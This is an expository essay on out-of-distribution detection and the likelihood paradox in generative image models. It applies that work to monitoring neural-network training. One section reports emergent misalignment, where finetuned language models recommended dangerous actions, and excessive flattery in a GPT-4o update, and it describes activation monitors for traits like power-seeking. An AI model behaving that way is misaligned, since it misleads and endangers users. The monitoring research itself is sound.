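# Lessons from out-of-distribution detection and open-set recognition for monitoring training

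## What novelty detectors and training monitors are each asked to do

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising that an input to a machine-learning model comes from a different distribution than the model's training data. In open-set recognition, a closely related task, the model must sort inputs into the classes it knows and also recognise inputs that belong to none of them. Both tasks exist because developers usually expect the data a model receives in use to follow the same distribution as its training data, which *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes as a closed-world assumption. The assumption fails when, for instance, a traffic-sign detector for European roads receives a picture of a Chinese sign.

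Monitoring a neural network's training is a newer problem that seems similar. The network changes at every training step, and its developers may want a warning when it acquires something new and dangerous, even if they cannot say beforehand what that would be. Researchers have spent a decade testing detectors for unfamiliar inputs but have only begun to test monitors for unfamiliar changes in a model. How much of the older work applies to these monitors depends on how similar the two tasks are.

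### Unfamiliar classes and unfamiliar appearances

Suppose someone gives a photograph of an airplane to a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs. The classifier outputs only a probability for "cat" and a probability for "dog", which add up to one, so it can't assign any probability to "neither". An OOD detector should flag the photograph. An open-set recogniser should label it "unknown" and still tell cats from dogs in other photographs.

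If the same classifier is shown a cat in thick fog, the picture is greyer and softer than anything in the training data, but "cat" is still the right answer. The airplane is a semantic shift, a change in what the data are about, while the fog is a surface shift, which changes appearance but not meaning. Most papers call the second kind covariate shift. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, state the difference in terms of probability. Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes while the probability of each label given the input, P(Y|X), stays the same. Under semantic shift, P(Y|X) changes. For a classifier trained only on dogs and cats, they use a dog in a raincoat as an example of covariate shift and a fox as an example of semantic shift.

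The two shifts can occur separately or together, so *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats them as independent axes. The airplane photograph probably differs from the training images along both, since it likely has a blue background and no fur. A detector that flags it may have responded to the sky. A fox on a lawn would be a harder and more informative test. Experiments in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) showed that detectors built for semantic shift rely heavily on surface shift.

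Whether a detector should flag the foggy cat depends on its purpose. A driver-assistance system that has never learned about bicycles needs to recognize a bicycle as an unknown concept. It may also need a warning at nightfall, when every category is familiar but accuracy could drop. Most detection research is about unknown concepts like the bicycle. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), a survey, describes semantic shift, the appearance of new categories, as the focal point of many of the field's tasks. Statisticians would call the kind of novelty a detector should find its "alternative". Every detector has an alternative, stated or not, because without one nobody can say whether an alarm over the foggy cat is a success or a mistake.

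### A score, a reference set and a threshold

Novelty detectors differ in their details, but nearly all have a score, a reference set and a threshold. The score gives each input a number, higher for stranger inputs. The reference set contains the examples that the detector treats as normal, and so determines which scores are ordinary. The threshold determines which scores raise an alarm. If the reference set already contains examples of what the detector is meant to catch, the detector will treat those as normal too.

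The simplest score for a classifier is one minus its largest softmax probability. The softmax, the last step of most classifiers, turns raw outputs into probabilities that add up to one. Suppose five ordinary pets receive scores of 0.01, 0.02, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.30, and four airplanes receive 0.08, 0.25, 0.40 and 0.45. With a threshold of 0.20, the detector flags one of the five pets and misses one of the four airplanes. The share of normal cases it flags is the false positive rate, here 20%, and the share of novel cases it misses is the false negative rate, here 25%. Raising the threshold to 0.35 lowers the false positive rate to zero but raises the false negative rate to 50%.

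Researchers use the AUROC to compare detectors without choosing a threshold. It is the area under a curve that plots the share of novel cases caught against the share of normal cases flagged, and it equals the chance that a random novel case scores above a random normal one. The nine photographs form 20 pairs of an airplane and a pet, and the airplane scores higher in 17 of them, so the AUROC is 17/20, or 0.85. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUROC does not account for how rare novel cases are, which matters in practice because a detector with a 2% false positive rate raises 20 false alarms in every 1,000 normal cases, even if there is only one novel case to find.

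Other scores need no class labels. A generative model, which learns to produce data like its training data, often assigns each input a likelihood, meaning a probability density. A higher likelihood means that the input is less surprising under the model. Because these densities are very small for images, papers report bits per dimension, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of the likelihood divided by the number of input dimensions. For a toy image of four pixels with a likelihood of 1/256, the logarithm is −8, and 8 divided by 4 gives 2 bits per dimension. A less likely image, with a likelihood of 1/4,096, would have 3. Small differences in bits per dimension can correspond to very large ratios of likelihood. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 dimensions, so a gap of 0.1 bits per dimension corresponds to a factor of about 2³⁰⁷. A detector can flag inputs of low likelihood,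 but *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) notes that some generative models give unfamiliar images higher likelihoods than familiar ones.

A detector can also measure distance from the reference set, and here the choice of space matters. As Salehi and colleagues point out, two images may be close pixel by pixel and far apart in the representation that a network has learned. Many detectors therefore work on activations, the numbers that a network computes internally while processing an input. A common choice is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance from the mean of the reference set in units of its usual variation in each direction:

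d(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Here μ is the mean of the reference set and Σ is its covariance matrix, which records how much the features vary and how they vary together. In a simple example, two activations vary independently, one tracking ear shape and the other brightness. Both average 10 over the reference set, but ear shape has a standard deviation of 1 and brightness a standard deviation of 5. An animal with an ear-shape value of 15 and ordinary brightness is therefore at a distance of 5, while a picture with a brightness of 15 and ordinary ears is at a distance of only 1. The scaling reduces the effect of features that vary widely in the reference set, but a large enough deviation in one of them still produces a large distance. A foggy photograph of an ordinary cat, with a brightness of 40, is at a distance of 6, farther out than the animal with the strange ears.

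A designer can set the threshold without ever seeing a novel case. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), which concerns AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps, defines a label-free monitor exactly. The designer computes every parameter from a set of trusted, successful runs and places the threshold at the 1 − α quantile of their scores. With α at 5% and 200 trusted runs, ten of those runs score above the threshold. A monitor that is fitted to labelled failures at any step does not meet the definition. (Somebody must still have judged the trusted runs to be successful, so "label-free" here means free of failure labels.) This threshold controls the false positive rate as long as new normal cases resemble the trusted runs, but it does not control the false negative rate, which depends on what the failures look like.

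### How the field began

The idea is older than deep learning. Christopher Bishop's 1994 paper *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* considers why industry hesitated to rely on neural networks, and identifies novel input data as an important source of their errors. Bishop proposed estimating how densely the training data cover each region of the input space and distrusting the network where the density is low. He demonstrated this on a network that monitored oil flow in pipelines.

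The reject option was already a familiar safeguard by then. In *Neural Networks*, Bishop (1995) describes a system that declines to classify an input if the largest class probability falls below a threshold, and might pass a doubtful medical image to a human expert instead. This looks just like the softmax score above, but it was meant for inputs that fall between known classes, such as an animal that could be a cat or a small dog. Geng, Huang and Chen (2018) stress in *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition* that the reject option still assumes every input belongs to some known class. If an airplane falls far from the boundary between cats and dogs, the classifier can confidently mislabel it.

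Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues first stated this problem formally in *Toward Open Set Recognition* (2013). They started from the support vector machine, a classifier that in its linear form separates classes with a flat boundary. Everything on one side is labelled "dog", however far it lies from any dog in the training data, so a raccoon on that side is labelled "dog" too. They proposed penalising open space risk, the fraction of the "dog" region that lies far from known examples. If that region has a volume of 100 and 90 of it is empty of training data, the risk is 0.9. Their method adds a second, parallel boundary, so that the "dog" region becomes a slab between the two, and adjusts both boundaries to keep open space risk and training error low.

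They also proposed a measure of how open a problem is:

openness = 1 − √(2 × training classes / (testing classes + target classes))

If a classifier is trained to identify cats and dogs and also encounters airplanes in testing, it has two training classes, two target classes and three testing classes, which gives an openness of 11%. With 98 unknown classes instead of one, openness rises to 80%. The formula counts unknown classes but does not measure how closely they resemble the known ones, even though that resemblance matters a good deal.

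Deep learning research took up the subject with *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016), which used the plain softmax score as its detector. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, the score separated familiar inputs from photographs of scenes with an AUROC of 0.95. The softmax probabilities were still a poor measure of confidence. A network trained on handwritten digits gave random noise an average confidence of 91%, yet the score separated noise from digits with an AUROC of 0.90, because confidence on real digits tended to be even higher. Unfamiliar inputs that resembled the training data were harder to detect. For a network that labelled parts of speech in newspaper text, the AUROC was 0.80 on tweets but only 0.61 on blog posts, which are closer to newspaper style. The field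 therefore had evidence from the start that high scores on conspicuously strange inputs say little about performance on subtle ones.

### Watching a model while it trains

In all of this work, the model is fixed while the inputs change, but training changes the model itself. Developers save copies of its parameters, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. Drift is the difference between two checkpoints, measured by comparing either their parameters or their activations on the same inputs.

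*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a training monitor. Every ten training steps, the researchers ran 115 neutral prompts through a language model, recorded the activations at one layer at the end of each prompt, and averaged them across prompts. They then measured how far this average had moved from its starting point along seven directions, each representing a trait such as honesty or power-seeking. For example, if the reading along the power-seeking direction was 1.2 before finetuning and is 1.9 at some checkpoint, the drift along it is 0.7. Errors are counted over checkpoints instead of inputs, so a false positive is a safe checkpoint that the monitor flags, and a false negative is a dangerous one that it misses. However, this monitor looks for a kind of change specified in advance, because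 the researchers chose the traits and fitted the alarm to measured misbehaviour.

The more ambitious proposal is to detect dangers without specifying them in advance, since a list of known dangers can miss others. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that language models trained further on insecure computer code, or on harmful medical advice, also recommend dangerous actions in conversations about other things. A tester with a checklist for code would have had little reason to look there, and Nghiem and colleagues note that the training loss, the error that training reduces, largely fails to reflect such behaviour. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) argue in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* that behavioural evaluations require knowing what to look for, whereas comparing two models' internals might reveal "unknown unknowns". They conjecture that such a comparison could have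 caught the excessive flattery in an April 2025 update of OpenAI's GPT-4o before its release.

A training monitor should find new structure, meaning a feature, circuit or disposition that the model has acquired and that affects what it computes. A feature is a pattern in the activations that represents something, and a circuit is a group of connected parts that carry out a computation together. *Crosscoding Through Time* tracks linguistic features across the checkpoints of language models and finds that some emerge, some persist and some disappear. The goal of the research agenda *Developmental Interpretability* is to build tools that detect, and eventually prevent, the sudden onset of dangerous capabilities.

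The easiest monitors to build use label-free signals, which are statistics that one can compute during training without labels or a named target, such as the loss or the effective rank of the features. Effective rank is roughly the number of directions over which the features spread. Features spread evenly over four directions have an effective rank of 4, while features that lie almost entirely along one direction have an effective rank close to 1. Choosing a label-free signal still requires an assumption about what kind of change to look for. Researchers watch effective rank because a fall in it is a sign of collapse, in which the features shrink into a few directions, but a dangerous new ability need not cause such a fall.

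### The analogy

| Role | Detector for inputs | Monitor for training |
|---|---|---|
| What receives a score | An input, such as a photograph | A checkpoint |
| Reference set | The training data | Earlier checkpoints |
| What should cause an alarm | A new class, such as the airplane | New structure that could be dangerous |
| What should not | Changed appearance, such as fog | Harmless drift |

The table is an analogy that still needs testing. Experiments on inputs establish facts about the middle column, but applying them to the right-hand column is an inference until someone tests it on training runs. Such tests are harder to set up than tests on photographs, where anyone can see that an airplane is not a cat. Kakati (2026) observes in *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder* that on natural data nobody knows what a network should have encoded at each checkpoint. The reference sets also differ,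 because the cat and dog photographs stay the same while the detector is in use, whereas even a healthy training run moves away from its earlier checkpoints.

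## Experiments in which generative models rate unfamiliar images as more likely

Bishop proposed in 1994 that a network should be distrusted wherever its training data are sparse, which requires a good estimate of the data's density. By 2018 deep generative models could produce convincing images, and many researchers expected their likelihoods to provide that estimate. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested this expectation in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* and found that models trained on photographs of animals and vehicles gave higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers than to their own training images.

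### The 2018 experiments

The tests covered three kinds of generative model. Glow is a normalizing flow, which turns an image into Gaussian noise through a chain of reversible steps and gives an exact likelihood. PixelCNN predicts each pixel from the pixels before it and multiplies the predicted probabilities to get the likelihood of the image. A variational autoencoder (VAE) compresses an image into a short code and reconstructs the image from it, but gives only a lower bound on the likelihood.

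The researchers trained each model on one data set and then scored images of the same size from another. They paired CIFAR-10 with SVHN, a collection of house numbers photographed from the street, and FashionMNIST, small greyscale pictures of clothing, with the handwritten digits of MNIST. These are the averages for Glow in bits per dimension, where a lower figure means a more likely image:

| Images scored | Glow trained on CIFAR-10 | Glow trained on FashionMNIST |
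|---|---|---|
| Training images | 3.386 | 2.902 |
| Test images from the same data set | 3.464 | 2.958 |
| Images from the other data set | 2.389 (SVHN) | 1.833 (MNIST) |
| One constant value everywhere | 0.589 (mid-grey) | 0.339 (black) |
| Random pixels | 15.773 | 8.686 |

The gap between SVHN and the CIFAR-10 test images is 1.075 bits per dimension. Over 3,072 dimensions that is about 3,300 bits, so an average SVHN image has a density about 2³³⁰⁰ times that of an average CIFAR-10 image. The whole histogram of SVHN likelihoods lies to the right of the CIFAR-10 histogram, so a few odd images can't explain the gap. PixelCNN and the VAE showed the same reversal on both pairs. Glow also assigned higher likelihoods to SVHN than to its training data after training on CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, and after training on ImageNet, a large and varied collection of photographs. The ImageNet model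 also assigned higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, though by a modest margin.

The failure occurs in only one direction for each pair of datasets. A Glow model trained on SVHN correctly gives CIFAR-10 images lower likelihoods than SVHN images, and one trained on MNIST correctly gives lower likelihoods to FashionMNIST. Someone who tested only these directions would have concluded that the detector worked.

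In the last two rows of the table, a plain grey square, which resembles nothing in CIFAR-10, scores as far more likely than any of the real data sets, while random static scores as far less likely. A detector based on this score would therefore reject the static but accept the grey square.

Nalisnick and colleagues also tried to fix the problem. They averaged the likelihoods of five Glow models trained from different starting points, since such ensembles can protect classifiers against overconfidence. The gap hardly changed. They then plotted bits per dimension during training to see whether stopping early would avoid the reversal, but the SVHN and CIFAR-10 curves never crossed.

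### Why SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10

To find the cause, the researchers concentrated on flows, whose likelihood splits into two parts that one can measure separately. If f is the function that turns an image x into noise z, the change-of-variables formula gives

log p(x) = log p_z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|

The first term is the log density of the resulting noise under a Gaussian distribution. The second, the volume term, measures how much f stretches the space around x. For example, if f doubles distances near x in one dimension, it maps an interval of width 0.1 around x to one of width 0.2 around z. That wider interval holds about twice as much probability as an interval of width 0.1 around z, so the density at x is twice the density at z and the volume term adds log 2, or 0.69.

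For Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the first term was slightly lower for SVHN, roughly as one would hope, but the volume term was much higher and outweighed it. To test whether the volume term caused the failure, the researchers built a version of Glow in which that term is the same for every input. They did this by letting its coupling layers, which transform part of the image at a time, shift values but not rescale them. SVHN was still more likely under this version, so the failure doesn't require a varying volume term.

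The constant-volume model is also simple enough to analyse. Let p* be the distribution of the training data and q the distribution of the unfamiliar data. The quantity of interest is the gap in average log-likelihood,

gap = E_q[log p(x)] − E_p*[log p(x)]

and a positive gap means that the unfamiliar data are more likely on average. The analysis approximates log p(x) near some point x₀ by its value there, its slope g and its matrix of second derivatives H, which describes its curvature:

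log p(x) ≈ log p(x₀) + gᵀ(x − x₀) + ½(x − x₀)ᵀH(x − x₀)

Averaging this over each distribution and subtracting removes the constant log p(x₀) and leaves

gap ≈ gᵀ(μ_q − μ_p*) + ½ Tr[H(Σ_q − Σ_p*)]

where μ and Σ are the means and covariance matrices of the two data sets, and Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. If both data sets have the same mean and x₀ is that mean, the slope term disappears. Only curvature and the difference in covariance remain.

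For constant-volume Glow the volume term has no curvature, so all of H comes from the Gaussian. A Gaussian's log density curves downwards everywhere. In each colour channel c, the curvature is −α_c²/σ², where σ² is the variance of the Gaussian and α_c is a number computed from the learned weights. The last ingredient is the variance of the actual pixels, summed over all positions in the image. In the three channels it is 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 for SVHN, against 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10. Hence

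gap ≈ −(1/2σ²)[α₁²(49.6 − 61.9) + α₂²(52.7 − 59.2) + α₃²(53.6 − 68.1)]

= (1/2σ²)[12.3α₁² + 6.5α₂² + 14.5α₃²]

Squares can't be negative, so the gap is positive or zero whatever weights the model has learned. This fits the observations that ensembles and more training don't help, since the gap has the same sign in every ensemble member and after any amount of training. Replacing the Gaussian with another distribution whose log density curves downwards, such as the logistic, would not change the sign either. Nalisnick and colleagues conclude that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, with roughly the same mean and a smaller variance.

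Even a model that has learned its training distribution exactly can assign a higher average log density to unfamiliar data than to its training data. Suppose the training distribution is a one-dimensional Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. For any data with mean 0, the model's average log density is −0.92 minus half the variance of the data. That gives −1.42 for the training data and −1.04 for unfamiliar data with mean 0 and variance 0.25.

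The researchers checked the analysis's predictions. Among the colour data sets they compared, ImageNet has the largest variance and SVHN the smallest, which matches the order of likelihoods under the ImageNet model. When they reduced the variance of images by moving every pixel towards mid-grey, the likelihoods of both CIFAR-10 and SVHN rose.

The calculation is still a crude approximation, as the researchers say themselves. The expansion is accurate only near the average image, and real photographs can be far from it. The two means are similar but differ by up to 38 steps on the 256-step brightness scale. The calculation applies to constant-volume flows, not to PixelCNN, the VAE or the ordinary Glow model that produced the figures in the table. Most seriously, it treats the covariance matrices as diagonal, which ignores every correlation between pixels. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph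 usually have almost the same colour, and a generative model can hardly avoid learning this.

### What flows learn about pixels

Two years later, *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2020) proposed an explanation based mainly on those correlations. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC against SVHN was 0.055, and with RealNVP, an older flow, it was 0.060. This means that a random house number received a lower likelihood than a random CIFAR-10 picture only about 6% of the time. When trained on SVHN and tested against CIFAR-10, both models scored above 0.98.

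They start by observing that maximum-likelihood training does not determine how likely a model rates unfamiliar images. They prove that for any bounded density and any finite set of unfamiliar images, another density exists that matches the first on every training image but gives the unfamiliar ones an arbitrarily high likelihood. Both densities do equally well on the training objective. Which one training produces depends on the model's inductive biases, meaning the preferences built into its architecture and training procedure.

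In a flow these biases come largely from the coupling layers. A coupling layer hides some of the pixels, passes the rest to a small network, and uses the network's outputs t and s to transform the hidden ones:

new value = (hidden pixel + t) × exp(s)

The likelihood increases with s, but a large s also magnifies whatever remains after the shift, and large values are improbable under the Gaussian. If a hidden pixel is 0.80 and the network predicts 0.79, shifting by the prediction leaves 0.01, which the layer can magnify fifty times to 0.5, still a fairly probable value. If the network predicts 0.30, the shift leaves 0.50, and the same magnification gives 25, which is almost impossible under a standard Gaussian. A coupling layer therefore produces a high likelihood when it predicts hidden pixels accurately, whether or not the picture shows anything familiar.

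Kirichenko and colleagues displayed the outputs of these small networks as images. In a RealNVP trained only on clothing, with hidden and visible pixels alternating in a checkerboard pattern, the networks still predicted the hidden pixels of handwritten digits well. A pixel surrounded by black is probably black, whether the image shows a digit or a shirt. The values of s were largest in backgrounds and other patches of a single colour. The outlines of the original digit were also still recognisable in the noise at the end of the flow.

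A flow can predict the hidden half of an unfamiliar image even when the visible half originally revealed little about it. The researchers trained a three-layer flow on images of clothing, alternately hiding the bottom and top halves, and tested it on digits. The first layer predicted the hidden half poorly, but the second and third predicted theirs almost perfectly. A network trained on clothing could not infer half a digit from the other half alone, but the first layer had encoded information about the top half in the bottom half, and the second layer used it. The researchers call this co-adaptation, and it works on nearly any structured image.

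If these two shortcuts cause the failure, blocking them should help. One modification changed the order in which the layers hide parts of the image, so that information about any quarter must pass through several layers before it can help predict that quarter. Another added a bottleneck to each small network, so that everything it computed had to pass through as few as 10 numbers. Either change alone made FashionMNIST more likely than MNIST on average. With the bottleneck, the likelihood of the clothing images stayed about the same while that of the digits fell, which is consistent with the argument about equally good densities. The improvement was smaller for a flow trained on CelebA, where SVHN remained slightly more likely than the faces under both modifications.

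A further experiment shows that the flows had enough capacity to separate image datasets. When the researchers trained RealNVP to raise the likelihood of CIFAR-10 and lower that of CelebA, it separated the two cleanly, but it still gave SVHN about the same likelihood as CIFAR-10. Likewise, training it to lower the likelihood of SVHN instead of CelebA did not separate CelebA from CIFAR-10.

### Low variance, local statistics or a poor fit

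The low-variance and local-statistics explanations overlap, since the pixels of a smooth, low-contrast image are also easy to predict. Both imply that greying an image should raise its likelihood. They differ over what happens when the architecture changes and the data stay the same. If pixel variance alone determined which dataset was rated more likely, a bottleneck in the coupling layers would not change the order, but it reversed the order for FashionMNIST and MNIST. Low variance is therefore not a complete explanation for flows, although this result doesn't refute the 2018 derivation, which doesn't cover RealNVP's varying volume term. A cleaner test would use static with the same pixel variance as SVHN, which should be about as likely as SVHN under the low-variance explanation and much less likely under the local-statistics one.

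The most direct evidence for local statistics comes from outside flows. Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh (2021), in *On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling*, trained an ordinary PixelCNN on CIFAR-10 and compared it with a restricted version that predicts each pixel only from earlier pixels within three positions of it. Pictures generated by the restricted model are consistent from pixel to pixel but depict nothing. On SVHN the two models scored the same, 2.13 bits per dimension. On CIFAR-10 itself the full model did better, with 3.12 against 3.25. Everything PixelCNN had learned about wider structure was therefore worth 0.13 bits per dimension on familiar images and nothing on house numbers, while SVHN's overall lead was 0.99 bits. The part of the likelihood that could distinguish the two data sets is real, but it is far too small to decide the ranking. (Several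 corrected scores try to isolate it.)

Results on greyscale images were similar. Among models trained on FashionMNIST, the restricted version scored 1.49 on MNIST and the full version 1.50, where lower is better. When Zhang and colleagues widened the restricted model's context from two positions to five, its score on FashionMNIST improved from 2.93 to 2.88, but its score on MNIST worsened slightly, from 1.48 to 1.51.

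A third explanation is that the true density of the training distribution may well be low at house numbers, but the models may have learned it badly. In that case, a better fit should improve detection. The 2018 training curves count against this, because the reversal was present throughout training. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained RealNVP models of several sizes on CelebA and found no consistent link between how well a model fitted faces and how well it detected CIFAR-10. They also fitted one Gaussian per class to the features of an ImageNet classifier, then deliberately worsened the fit by moving the covariance matrices towards the identity matrix. Detection improved steadily as the fit got worse.

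Li and colleagues give a small example in which a model that fits the familiar data worse is better at detecting unfamiliar data. Familiar data follow a Gaussian with mean 0, unfamiliar data one with mean 2, and both have variance 1. A model correctly centred at 0 assigns −2 and 2 the same likelihood, although −2 is much more likely to be familiar, and its AUROC is about 0.86. Moving the model's centre far below 0 makes it fit the familiar data very badly, but larger values now always get a lower likelihood, and the AUROC rises to 0.92.

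Some evidence suggests that better density estimation helps. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Järve, Haavel and Kull, 2025) compared density estimators on the features of a CIFAR-10 classifier, using unfamiliar classes that resemble CIFAR-10. A diffusion model reached an AUROC of 0.87, a single Gaussian 0.69 and a mixture of Gaussians 0.63. On a 200-class subset of ImageNet, however, the diffusion model reached 0.52 and the single Gaussian 0.71. A better estimator can help in some feature spaces, but misestimation has little support as an explanation of the failure on pixels. That explanation is also hard to separate fully from the local-statistics account. Kirichenko and colleagues agree that flows stop well short of the best possible fit, and argue that the architecture determines where the misplaced probability goes.

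### Diffusion models and continuous flows

Diffusion models have replaced the models of 2018 for most image generation. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, and its likelihood for an image can be computed by following the image along the path that the model defines between data and pure noise. In *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) computed likelihoods this way for a diffusion model trained on the pixels of CIFAR-10, and the model again assigned a higher likelihood to SVHN than to CIFAR-10.

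*DUO* (Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic, 2026) reports a somewhat different failure. The likelihood of its diffusion models had an average AUROC of 0.584 over 12 pairs of data sets, and 0.545 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN. These scores are close to chance (0.5), so the likelihood barely separated familiar from unfamiliar images, rather than ranking the unfamiliar ones higher. Even in the easier direction, with SVHN as the familiar data, the AUROC against CIFAR-10 was only 0.635, whereas the older flows had scored above 0.98. The two results may differ because computing a diffusion model's likelihood involves numerical choices, but neither would support a usable detector.

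Many detectors built on diffusion models measure reconstruction error instead of likelihood. They add noise to an image, use the model to remove it, and compare the result with the original. In the comparison by Javid and colleagues, one such method reached 0.944 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN and averaged 0.817. It fell to 0.462, slightly worse than guessing, when CIFAR-100 was familiar and CIFAR-10 was not. The researchers prove that even the best possible denoiser can have a lower error on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones, because some unfamiliar images are easier to denoise. In a one-dimensional version of their example, the familiar data lie at −1 and +1 and the unfamiliar data at 0. Under heavy noise the best guess is always close to 0, so the error is about 1 for familiar points and about 0 for unfamiliar ones. This result concerns reconstruction error, not likelihood, but it makes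 it seem even less likely that misestimation is the root cause.

Ordinary flows still have this problem too. Kim (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, proposes a repaired score to address it. *Likelihood Training of Cascaded Diffusion Models via Hierarchical Volume-preserving Maps* (2025) reports large gains against SVHN, but it uses a typicality test instead of the plain likelihood.

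Cao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Local Diagnostics of Continuous Normalizing Flow for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, used a speech generator built as a continuous flow, which carries noise to data along a smooth path, to find mispronounced sounds in recordings of 78 children. In one example, the model gave a mispronounced vowel in "cat" a higher likelihood than the correct vowel, and plain noise a lower one. This reversal was not the general rule in the test. Across the whole collection, likelihood detected mispronunciations better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.641, while a method based on speech recognition reached 0.915.

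The clearest improvement comes from changing what the model describes. Kirichenko and colleagues had already trained RealNVP on features from an image classifier instead of pixels, and the order came out right for every pair they tried. The AUROC was almost 1 in every case except CIFAR-10 against SVHN. The features had 1,792 dimensions, more than half as many as the pixels, so the smaller number of dimensions can't be the whole reason. Later work with diffusion models improved the difficult pair further:

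| Model trained on CIFAR-10 | What it describes | AUROC against SVHN | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glow | Pixels | 0.055 | Kirichenko and colleagues |
| RealNVP | Pixels | 0.060 | Kirichenko and colleagues |
| Diffusion model | Pixels | 0.545 | Javid and colleagues |
| RealNVP | Features of an ImageNet classifier | 0.733 | Kirichenko and colleagues |
| Diffusion model | Features of a CIFAR-10 classifier | 0.933 | Järve and colleagues |

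The rows come from different experiments, so small differences between them mean little, but the gap between pixels and features is large.

Training a generative model on features from an encoder network doesn't always make it good at detecting unfamiliar images. Järve and colleagues trained a diffusion model on features of 200 ImageNet classes. On similar unfamiliar classes, its AUROC was 0.52, close to guessing, while a simple nearest-neighbour distance on the same features reached 0.82. They suspect that their model was too small for 200 classes. The choice of encoder also matters. Ding and colleagues used ImageNet as the familiar data and tried three encoders trained without labels. The average AUROC was 0.93 with DINOv2 and 0.87 with DINO, but 0.64 with MAE, an encoder that learns by filling in hidden patches of images. Against iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs,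 the MAE version scored 0.41, worse than chance. Other detectors also did badly on the MAE features, which suggests that the problem was the features rather than the likelihood.

When a density model is fitted to an encoder's features, the encoder determines which differences between images are large and which are small. A classifier's features emphasise what separates its classes, so using them partly determines which alternative to the training distribution the detector tests for. The choice of features would presumably matter in the same way for a likelihood computed over a model's checkpoints, although none of these experiments tested one.

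## Corrections to the likelihood score and what each assumes

Starting in 2019, researchers proposed corrections to the likelihood score, which can rank unfamiliar images above a model's training data. These corrections keep the generative model but use its likelihood differently. Most work on the two dataset pairs that exposed the problem, CIFAR-10 against SVHN and FashionMNIST against MNIST, but each assumes something about what novel inputs look like and fails where that assumption is false.

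### Typicality

A Glow model trained on FashionMNIST gives an all-black image a higher density than any other input that researchers tried, yet it never generates one. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) explains this with the geometry of high dimensions. A standard Gaussian in d dimensions is densest at its centre, but nearly all its samples lie about √d away because there is far more volume at that distance. That distance is about 55 in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image. Samples nearly always fall in the typical set, which contains the inputs whose negative log-likelihood is close to the average, the entropy H of the distribution.

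The test flags a batch of M inputs if

|(1/M) Σ −log p(xₘ) − H| > ε

The researchers estimate H from the training images. They set ε by drawing many batches from held-out familiar images and choosing a value that only about 1% of these batches exceed.

For Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the training images average 3.39 bits per dimension. Two house-number images at 2.2 and 2.6 bits would average 2.4, which is 0.99 from the training average. The grey square, at 0.59, is 2.80 away, and random static, at 15.77, is 12.38 away. The typicality test can therefore reject both the square and the static.

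With two images per batch, the test flagged 42% of SVHN batches and, for Glow trained on FashionMNIST, 14% of MNIST batches. With ten images per batch, it flagged every batch from both datasets, and it raised false alarms on 1–2% of familiar batches. Many detectors have to judge images one at a time, which is harder. Dauncey, Holmes and colleagues (2024), in *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models*, measured an AUROC of 0.860 for distinguishing single SVHN images from CIFAR-10 images, but only 0.368 when the unfamiliar images were faces from CelebA.

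The test assumes that novel inputs have unusual likelihoods, but sometimes they don't. When Glow was trained on CelebA, the likelihoods of CIFAR-10 images peaked at almost the same value as those of faces. The average for CIFAR-10 images was closer to the training average than the average for held-out faces was, so no threshold could separate the two. Testing in batches also assumes that novel inputs arrive together and deviate in the same direction. Two images at 2.39 and 4.39 bits average exactly 3.39, so the test would pass them.

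### The dispute about the typical set

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, object that the choice of the typical set is arbitrary. Their example amounts to a biased coin that lands heads 75% of the time. In 100 flips, typical sequences have about 75 heads. The sequence of 100 heads is not typical, although it is 3²⁵, or about 850 billion, times as probable as any particular sequence with 75 heads. Replacing one 75-head sequence in the typical set with the all-heads sequence would give a set of the same size and slightly higher probability, so small size and high probability can't be reasons to prefer the typical set.

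They attribute the failure to estimation error in the model. Nobody would expect to draw a house number from the true CIFAR-10 distribution, however many images they drew. If its true probability is zero, a perfect model would give it zero likelihood, and the uncorrected likelihood score would work.

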